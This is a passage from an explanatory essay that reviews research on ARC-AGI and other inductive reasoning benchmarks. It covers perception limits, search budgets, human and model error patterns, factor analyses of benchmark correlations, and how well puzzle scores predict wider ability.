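The models did far worse when they received the same tasks as images. o3's score fell to 29.2%, Claude's to 6.9% and Gemini's to 5.8%. These scores underestimate how well the models could find rules, because all three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. o3 stated it for 40.0% of the tasks, Claude for 14.4% and Gemini for 23.5%, which is about four times Gemini's score. The models often got the size of the grid wrong or put an object slightly out of place.

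Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to measure how much of models' failure on visual puzzles comes from poor perception. They had a model describe each image in words without seeing the others, so that the description couldn't give away a pattern across the images. A model then received the images together with the descriptions and solved the puzzle. They tested this on three benchmarks:

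- Mini-ARC has smaller and simpler puzzles in the style of ARC.
- ACRE shows which objects make a board light up, and asks whether new combinations will.
- Bongard-LOGO shows drawings that share a concept and drawings that lack it, and asks which group a new drawing belongs to.

| Benchmark | Model | Images only | Images and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |
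| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |

LLaVA-1.5 is a much weaker model than GPT-4o, but when it reasoned from GPT-4o's descriptions for ACRE, its score rose to 82.5%, not far below the 93.0% that GPT-4o achieved alone. Most of the difference between the two models on this benchmark therefore seems to come from visual perception.

The researchers also read the models' reasoning on a sample of tasks and traced about 80% of the failures to perception. With images only, perception accounted for 39 of 44 failures on Mini-ARC and 32 of 38 on each of the other benchmarks.

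These counts probably exaggerate the role of perception, because Wang and colleagues blamed each failure on the earliest mistake. If a model misread an image and would also have missed the rule, they counted only the misreading. In the Mini-ARC sample, adding descriptions cut the perception failures from 39 to 24, but reasoning failures rose from 5 to 13. In about half of the cases where the perception failure disappeared, the model would evidently have failed at reasoning too.

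Wang and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to better perception. That claim is also too strong, because a model that describes some squares as "an L-shape in the corner" has already done part of the abstraction. They used two fairly old models, neither of which was a reasoning model.

The results apply directly to tests that use images. ARC Prize normally gives language models the grid puzzles as digits, so the models don't have to recognise colours or count cells in a picture. But a grid is harder to read as text, because two cells that touch vertically may be dozens of characters apart. Wang and colleagues point out that people also find ARC puzzles much harder as text.

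### Solving the grids as pictures

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, took the opposite approach and treated every puzzle as a task of turning one picture into another. Their network, VARC, has 18 million weights and uses no language. It places the grid on a larger canvas and processes it in small patches, as image-recognition networks do. During training, the researchers varied the grid's size and position on the canvas so that VARC would learn that these usually don't matter. They trained it on about 400,000 pairs of grids based on the public training tasks, then used test-time training on each new puzzle.

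VARC solved 54.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 8.3% of ARC-AGI-2. Combining several networks raised these scores to 60.4% and 11.1%. An earlier study had put the average person at 60.2% on ARC-AGI-1. Without the features VARC borrowed from image recognition, a network of the same size scored 27.7 points lower on ARC-AGI-1, about half as much. A low score can therefore reflect an unsuitable way of representing the grid.

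VARC still had to learn each new puzzle's rule from a few examples, so its results don't show that ARC puzzles test only vision. But VARC never states a rule, so nobody can grade its rules as Beger and colleagues graded o3's. ARC's designers don't publish the rules behind the puzzles either, and *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned the intended logic.

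### How the amount of search affects a score

A score also depends on how many possible answers a system considers. If each attempt has a probability *p* of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is:

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

If *p* is 1%, the chance that at least one attempt is right is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and more than 99.9% for 1,000. The system must still pick out the right attempt. If it writes its rules as programs, it can discard those that fail on a demonstration, although a bigger search will also find more unintended rules that fit the demonstrations. Otherwise, it can choose the most common answer, which works if the wrong answers differ from one another more than the right ones do. VARC solved 35.9% of the tasks when it processed each puzzle in one position and size and gave one answer. Choosing the most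 common answer across 510 versions of each puzzle raised this to 49.8%, and allowing the usual two answers raised it to 54.5%.

Test-time training has a similar effect. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, trained VARC and the Tiny Recursive Model under the same conditions and varied the amount of training on each test puzzle. Showing the networks about 20 times as many examples raised the score in all 20 comparisons, typically by 5 or 6 points, though each result comes from a single run. It also took more than ten times as much computing time. For VARC, the time for all 400 tasks rose from 12–18 hours on one graphics processor to more than 190. If two papers reported scores this far apart, they could easily credit the difference to a better network when one network had only trained for longer.

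Searching by trying out rules and rejecting them is a normal part of induction, but a higher score may come from more search instead of better guesses. For this reason, ARC Prize, which treats intelligence as efficiency, plots each score against the cost of the run, as its *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes.

Cost figures need care too. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, calculate that the cost of a high score on ARC-AGI-1 fell 390-fold in the year between o3 and GPT-5.2, but they attribute most of this to running fewer attempts in parallel. Judging by its share of the computation, o3's cheaper run cost about $26 per task, and it scored only 12 points lower than the expensive one. Cost per task also leaves out spending before the test. NVARC's $0.20, for example, doesn't include the cost of making its synthetic puzzles and training on them.

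### People's mistakes

People also use unintended rules. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from a study of more than 1,700 people. For each puzzle, they started with a program that solves it and had a language model suggest small changes. They kept a changed program only if it reproduced the person's wrong grid exactly. They found such a program for 49% of the wrong answers they considered.

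The resulting programs were generally shorter than the correct ones, even after allowing for the method's tendency to shorten them. About 21% of the wrong answers they reproduced came from rules that fitted only some of the demonstrations. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer matched a rule that coloured the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two demonstrations but not the third. Many people evidently settle on a simple rule without checking it against every demonstration.

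The models that LeGris and colleagues tested made similar mistakes. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B solved 25% of the puzzles at low reasoning effort and 72% at high effort, and its wrong rules were simpler at low effort. Better models made more sensible mistakes. On puzzles that both people and models had got wrong at least once, 40% of the wrong answers reproduced for Qwen3.5-27B came from rules that fitted some of the demonstrations, and another 7% came from rules that fitted all of them. For GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, the figures were 20% and 3%.

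These figures seem to conflict with Beger and colleagues' results, in which 52% of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule that fitted every demonstration. Much of the difference probably comes from the method. LeGris and colleagues could find only rules within a few changes of the correct program, and a rule about the order of the colour codes would usually take many more changes to reach. ConceptARC's simpler puzzles may also allow more alternative rules.

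LeGris and colleagues weaken the case that every odd rule shows a model isn't reasoning. But they studied only wrong answers, so their results don't contradict the finding that people's correct answers rest on the intended rule more often than o3's do. They also found that puzzle difficulty was more similar between models (rank correlations of 0.49–0.82) than between people and each model (0.30–0.34).

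The comparison in ConceptARC may also be unfair because people saw colours and the models saw digits. If people had seen digits, they might have used the order of the digits too. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that other researchers have used scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that those scores don't justify the claim.

### Whether a stated rule is the one used

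Grading stated rules makes sense only if solvers accurately report the rules they used, and people sometimes don't. Among the human rules that Beger and colleagues could classify, 5% didn't fit the demonstrations even though the person had drawn the right grid. Those people presumably used a better rule than the one they wrote down. The figure for o3 was 6.3%, so on this measure it described its rules about as well as people did.

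Beger and colleagues also checked whether the rule each model gave matched the grid it produced, even when the grid was wrong. On the digit version, the two matched for 98% of o3's answers, 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. This check rules out explanations that have nothing to do with the answer, but it can't show which rule the model used. In the puzzle about the middle colour, the intended rule and Claude's rule lead to the same correct grid, so a model could solve the puzzle with one rule and describe another.

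The stated rules also vary between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times on only about 55% of them. The study's percentages are therefore better evidence of a model's general tendencies than of how it solved any particular puzzle.

### Perception in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to test reasoning instead of perception, and argues that perception doesn't limit models on the benchmark. It cites harness tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 could play one game only with the Duke researchers' software, although the input format was the same without it.

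In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the independent researcher Banwait argues that perception is the main obstacle. Banwait tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of the game ls20. When the model received the screen as a grid of numbers, it used 200–300 actions without finishing the level. When it received an image, it finished in 12–24 actions. With an image, a description of the layout and the ability to run code, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for a person.

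This was a single trial of one level, so it isn't conclusive. In another of Banwait's tests, on a harder level, the model failed with images alone and succeeded in 6 actions after reading a briefing. But the briefing explained what the objects did and how the game worked, which the player is supposed to discover, so the improvement is as much evidence of poor exploration or reasoning as of poor perception.

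The two sets of results are compatible. Claude's supporting software let it analyse the game with Python, and a program can find walls and shapes that a model would struggle to see by reading a grid of numbers. A model may therefore be able to solve a game from numbers but still waste many actions because it reads them badly.

### Models from 2026

Newer models may still depend on the digits. Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2's score, averaged over two runs, fell from 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The model may have been using numerical patterns, or it may have had more practice with digits, as people have with base 10.

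Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models can use a rule in different ways. Besides solving 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks in the normal way, a model had to do five other things with each rule:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

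Under normal scoring, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the tasks, while the open models scored lower, with Kimi K2.5 solving 63% and MiniMax M2.5 solving 73%. All five models scored 25 to 52 points lower when they had to succeed at everything on the list. This stricter requirement also separated models with similar normal scores, with Gemini meeting it on about 58% of the tasks and Claude on 38%.

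Much of the drop is arithmetic, because even a model that is 90% reliable at each of the five things will often fail at least one. To allow for this, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when asked for the five different things, and in 20.2% when asked for the same thing five times. Using the rule in different ways was therefore only slightly harder than using it repeatedly in the same way.

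When a model had written a correct program for a task but made a mistake in another test of that task, its answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. Most of these mistakes therefore didn't come from consistently applying an unintended rule. The researchers say that models contradict rules they have stated correctly, but each test was a separate conversation, so the model couldn't see its program and had to find the rule again. Models don't always manage this, and GPT-5.4 passed every test on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both.

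The models succeeded at all five things on only 1–8% of 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote. This result is hard to judge because no people took the same tests. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and all are older than the models that now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

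## Whether inductive scores predict ability elsewhere

If inductive tasks measure general reasoning better than other benchmarks do, scores on them should also better predict how a model will do on unfamiliar work of other kinds. Matrix puzzles came to be used in human intelligence testing partly because they predict people's results elsewhere. To test this in models, a researcher could take a few dozen released at about the same time, record their scores on ARC-AGI-2 and on a knowledge benchmark, and then give them new, unrelated tasks. The results would support the claim if the ARC-AGI-2 scores predicted them more accurately than the knowledge scores did.

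Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* proposes a similar test, which is to find an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and see whether its scores rise and fall with models' general capability. Epoch AI left this for later. The test is hard to run because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for it. There are also few models to compare. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.9, so one benchmark would have to predict far better than another before anyone could be sure of the difference. Most of the available evidence is therefore indirect and comes from correlations among existing benchmarks.

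### One factor behind many scores

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The table gives the correlations between four of them. HellaSwag tests common sense. The history questions and the statistics and algebra questions come from MMLU.

| | GSM8K | Statistics and algebra | US history |
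|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics and algebra | 0.80 | | |
| US history | 0.67 | 0.78 | |
| HellaSwag | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

All the correlations are positive, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. Factor analysis can show whether a single hidden ability could produce this pattern. A test's loading is its correlation with the hidden ability. If two tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.83 for GSM8K, 0.96 for statistics and algebra and 0.81 for US history fit the first three correlations. For example, the product for GSM8K and the statistics and algebra test is 0.83 × 0.96, or 0.80. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that the hidden ability accounts for, which averages 76% for these three tests.

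HellaSwag does not fit the pattern. A loading of 0.70 would match its correlation with GSM8K, but would predict a correlation of about 0.57 with US history, and the actual correlation is 0.82. HellaSwag and US history must share something that GSM8K lacks. Ilić and Gignac had the same problem on a larger scale, and added a second, weaker factor for tests of knowledge and reading. Their general factor still accounted for 66% of the variation across all 12 tests, compared with the usual 40–50% in people.

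This shows that models' abilities are correlated, at least on tests like these, but not that an inductive test would best measure what they share. Ilić and Gignac had hoped to find a separate factor for fluid reasoning, which they represented with HellaSwag, GSM8K and some elementary mathematics, but they accept that none of these measures it well. They also doubt whether "intelligence" is the right word for the general factor, since it may only reflect how much the models had learned.

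#### Size and age

Scores on different tests can also rise together because of model size. A bigger model usually knows more history and is also better at arithmetic, even if the two skills have little to do with each other. In Ilić and Gignac's data, scores on the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of weights. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a stand-in for size. Kearns's statistical model, which treats size and ability separately, predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than a rival method that mixes them.

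Release dates have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types. It warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures, because a model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test. A strong correlation between ARC-AGI-2 and another benchmark across models released over several years would therefore prove very little.

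Age doesn't fully explain the correlation between scores, though. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation, and still accounted for 77% after the average improvement over time was subtracted. The paper also reports that when reasoning models arrived, the share of variation explained by this general factor fell from 92% to 64% on a set of four benchmarks. That would fit the idea that developers had begun to specialise, but the 64% figure comes from only four models.

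### Where ARC-AGI fits

Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another using models tested on more than one of them, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

In the Claudiness analysis, which uses the data behind an earlier version of the index, one component accounts for about half the variation. GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, has the largest weight in that component. ARC-AGI isn't among the 12 benchmarks that make up most of the weight, but that is weak evidence about its value, because Epoch AI left out benchmarks from before 2023, including ARC-AGI-1, and had to estimate many missing scores.

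The second component is smaller and only borderline significant. Models that score highly on it are good at long practical tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Claude. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence about why scores rise together. One underlying ability might improve performance on everything, in which case a good inductive test might measure it. Or developers might have to improve each ability separately, and do so because customers want all of them. Scores would still rise together, but skill at puzzles would be a poor guide to other abilities, and could stop rising with them as soon as developers changed their priorities.

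The closest thing to a direct comparison of predictors is Epoch AI's attempt to predict METR's results, which chrisg777 summarises in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. METR is an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI model can complete. Single benchmarks typically explained 62% of the variation, less than the combined index did. A few did better, but none shared more than 13 models with METR's data, so chrisg777 attributes this to chance. Averaging many imperfect tests seems safer than trying to pick the best one.

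#### A separate axis for puzzles

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives ARC-AGI a much clearer place. Its starting point is that people find ARC puzzles easy and GPQA questions very hard, while many models are the other way round. No single scale can represent both. The analysis therefore gives every model four abilities, *θ₁* to *θ₄*, and predicts its score on a benchmark roughly as follows:

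expected score = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *S*(*a₁θ₁* + *a₂θ₂* + *a₃θ₃* + *a₄θ₄* − *d*)

Here *g* is the score from guessing, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, each *a* is the benchmark's loading on one ability, and *S* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Take a puzzle benchmark with no guessing, a difficulty of 1, a loading of 2 on the first ability and a loading of 0.1 on the second. A model with abilities of 1 and 0 should score *S*(1), or 73%. A model with abilities of 0 and 3 should score only *S*(−0.7), or 33%, because the second ability has little effect on this benchmark's score.

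ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and another puzzle benchmark, VPCT, depend almost entirely on fluid intelligence, one of the four abilities in the analysis. The others are scientific knowledge and reasoning, performance on long practical tasks, and skill at older question-answering tests. The four abilities predicted held-out scores far better than a single one.

If this is right, ARC-AGI measures a real ability that science questions miss, but that ability is one of several and not the basis of the others. The evidence for the split is weaker than the labels suggest. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different axes until the analysts added assumptions, such as that newer models in a family tend to be better. The analysis also includes groups of people as test takers. Because people do so well on the puzzles and so badly on the science questions, including them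 may place the two kinds of test on separate axes even if the same models tend to do well on both.

In ARC Prize's results, models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 have scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3. A score on one inductive benchmark can therefore be a poor predictor of scores on another, even when both have the same designers.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

Some researchers think factor analysis is the wrong tool for AI. The ADeLe Team points out that it can only detect abilities on which the models in a sample differ. For example, nearly all language models failed ARC-AGI-1 in mid-2024, and nearly all the leading ones passed it by late 2026. Scores that hardly vary can't correlate with anything, so the same benchmark could look worthless or highly informative depending on the year of the study. Different studies have found one, two and three factors, which the team attributes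 to changing populations of models and narrow selections of tests.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) presents an alternative called ADeLe. This method defines the abilities first, then rates every question by how much of each it demands. It has 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two, Volume and Atypicality, cover other things that make a question harder. Volume accounts for the amount of work, since ten simple additions are more likely to produce a mistake than one but need no more mathematical ability. Atypicality accounts for how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised common kinds of question.

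The researchers used a language model to rate 16,108 questions on these scales, then tested 15 models on the questions. They estimated each model's abilities from how its success rate fell as the demands rose. In a simplified example with four abilities, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model is predicted to fail because it has only 2 of the 4 needed in the second ability, and its strength in the third can't make up for that.

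#### How purely benchmarks measure reasoning

The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to check whether 14 benchmarks measure the abilities their designers claim. Its validity figures match the number of abilities that are both claimed and measured, divided by the number that are claimed, measured or both. The highest figure was two out of five, or 40%, for a science test called SciBench. Nine benchmarks scored zero, including a set of questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and a set called "Reasoning".

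A zero is not as bad as it sounds, because Zhou and colleagues expect a benchmark to include enough questions at every level of an ability. A test of only hard logic puzzles could fail for having no easy ones. A benchmark also loses marks if its questions require abilities that its designers didn't mention. The figures are good evidence that many reasoning scores also measure other things, but they don't show that the questions can be answered without reasoning. None of the 14 was an ARC-AGI benchmark.

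#### How well the profiles predict success

To test the profiles, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model to estimate, from a question's ratings, the model's chance of answering it correctly. They measured how often the predictor gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would achieve 50%. The predictors achieved between 78% and 88%, depending on the model, on new questions from familiar tasks, and between 73% and 85% on tasks they had never seen. Predictors that used the question's text instead of its ratings did worse, especially on new tasks.

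These good results come from a profile of many abilities. The study didn't compare that profile with an ARC-AGI score, so it doesn't show that the score would predict any worse. The models it tested are also old, with OpenAI's o1 among the newest.

A model's size largely determined its knowledge, whereas reasoning models improved in logic, quantitative reasoning, and learning and abstraction. This favours testing reasoning separately, because a benchmark that mainly tested knowledge would have missed much of that improvement.

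### What ARC-AGI caught and what it missed

The best score on ARC-AGI-1 jumped when o3, a reasoning model, arrived at the end of 2024. GSM8K could hardly have shown such a change, because GPT-4o was already close to full marks in Mirzadeh and colleagues' tests. Defenders of inductive tests can fairly say that ARC-AGI-1 scores reflected the arrival of reasoning models when scores on some of the best-known benchmarks had no room left to rise.

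But this may only mean that ARC-AGI-1 was still hard. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) turns a detective board game into a benchmark in which models read a story in instalments and answer open-ended questions about the case. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5%. About half of that improvement came suddenly, with the arrival of reasoning models. So scores also jumped with reasoning models on a test that uses ordinary language and requires a good deal of everyday knowledge.

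There is also some doubt about how much of o3's jump came from better reasoning. When announcing the result, Chollet noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks (quoted in Willison, 2024).

ARC-AGI-3 was a much less useful guide in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which badly understated its general reasoning. According to OpenAI, the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. It had also beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a video game released after its training data ended, so it could evidently cope with at least some new games.

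The harness accounts for part of this, since the model did much better on the public games when it could keep its earlier reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 may also have exposed a real weakness in exploring an unfamiliar world, which is a different skill from proving theorems. That supports using it as a test of exploration, but not as a test of general reasoning, which should also detect the reasoning needed to solve an open mathematical problem.

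A high score doesn't guarantee ability elsewhere either. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system was AGI. These are individual cases, and a benchmark can have exceptions in both directions and still predict well on average. But they show that judging a model by one inductive score is risky.

### What should replace a saturated benchmark

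Chollet's answer is to keep building new benchmarks until nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize says the ARC-AGI series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. For the next version, which would be ARC-AGI-4, it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.

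This approach doesn't need any single score to predict anything, because each benchmark only has to expose a gap. But a designer who looks for tasks that AI fails will find them whether or not the failures matter elsewhere, and Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which the top models do badly also get more attention. The ideas for the next generation of benchmarks would also change the principle, because they involve improving an AI system or coming up with an important innovation, which very few people can do, whereas most people can solve a grid puzzle.

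Another option is to measure real work directly. METR reports its results in hours of human labour, and the Remote Labor Index and SWE-bench use practical tasks. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that METR's measure has a concrete meaning that the index lacks, but is narrower. The ADeLe Team similarly objects that task length is only one of the things that make a task hard.

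For someone deciding whether to use a model, real work is probably the better test. An employer who wants routine software repairs may not care whether the model remembers a similar fix or works one out, but the difference matters a great deal if the next job is new. However, tests of real work are hard to protect from recall and to mark fairly, as the history of SWE-bench shows.

Fodor distrusts benchmarks of every kind as evidence of general ability, mainly because designers assume that a task that requires insight from people also requires it from a model. The designers of FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished mathematics problems, say that it demands deep understanding, but they mark only the final answers. Fodor also notes that on GPQA, human experts had a bigger advantage over non-experts on the hardest questions, whereas language models did about equally well on the hardest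 and the easier ones, which suggests that the models were not answering the way the experts did. Fodor would rather test models with misleading or altered questions and study the models' internal workings.

In early 2025, Fodor criticised benchmarks and concluded that language models lack robust competence in many reasoning tasks. The criticism has held up better than the conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol proved an open conjecture, so it could not have copied the proof from existing answers. Yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which supports Fodor's warning about inferring general ability from a benchmark score, although this score understated the model's ability and Fodor feared that scores would overstate it.
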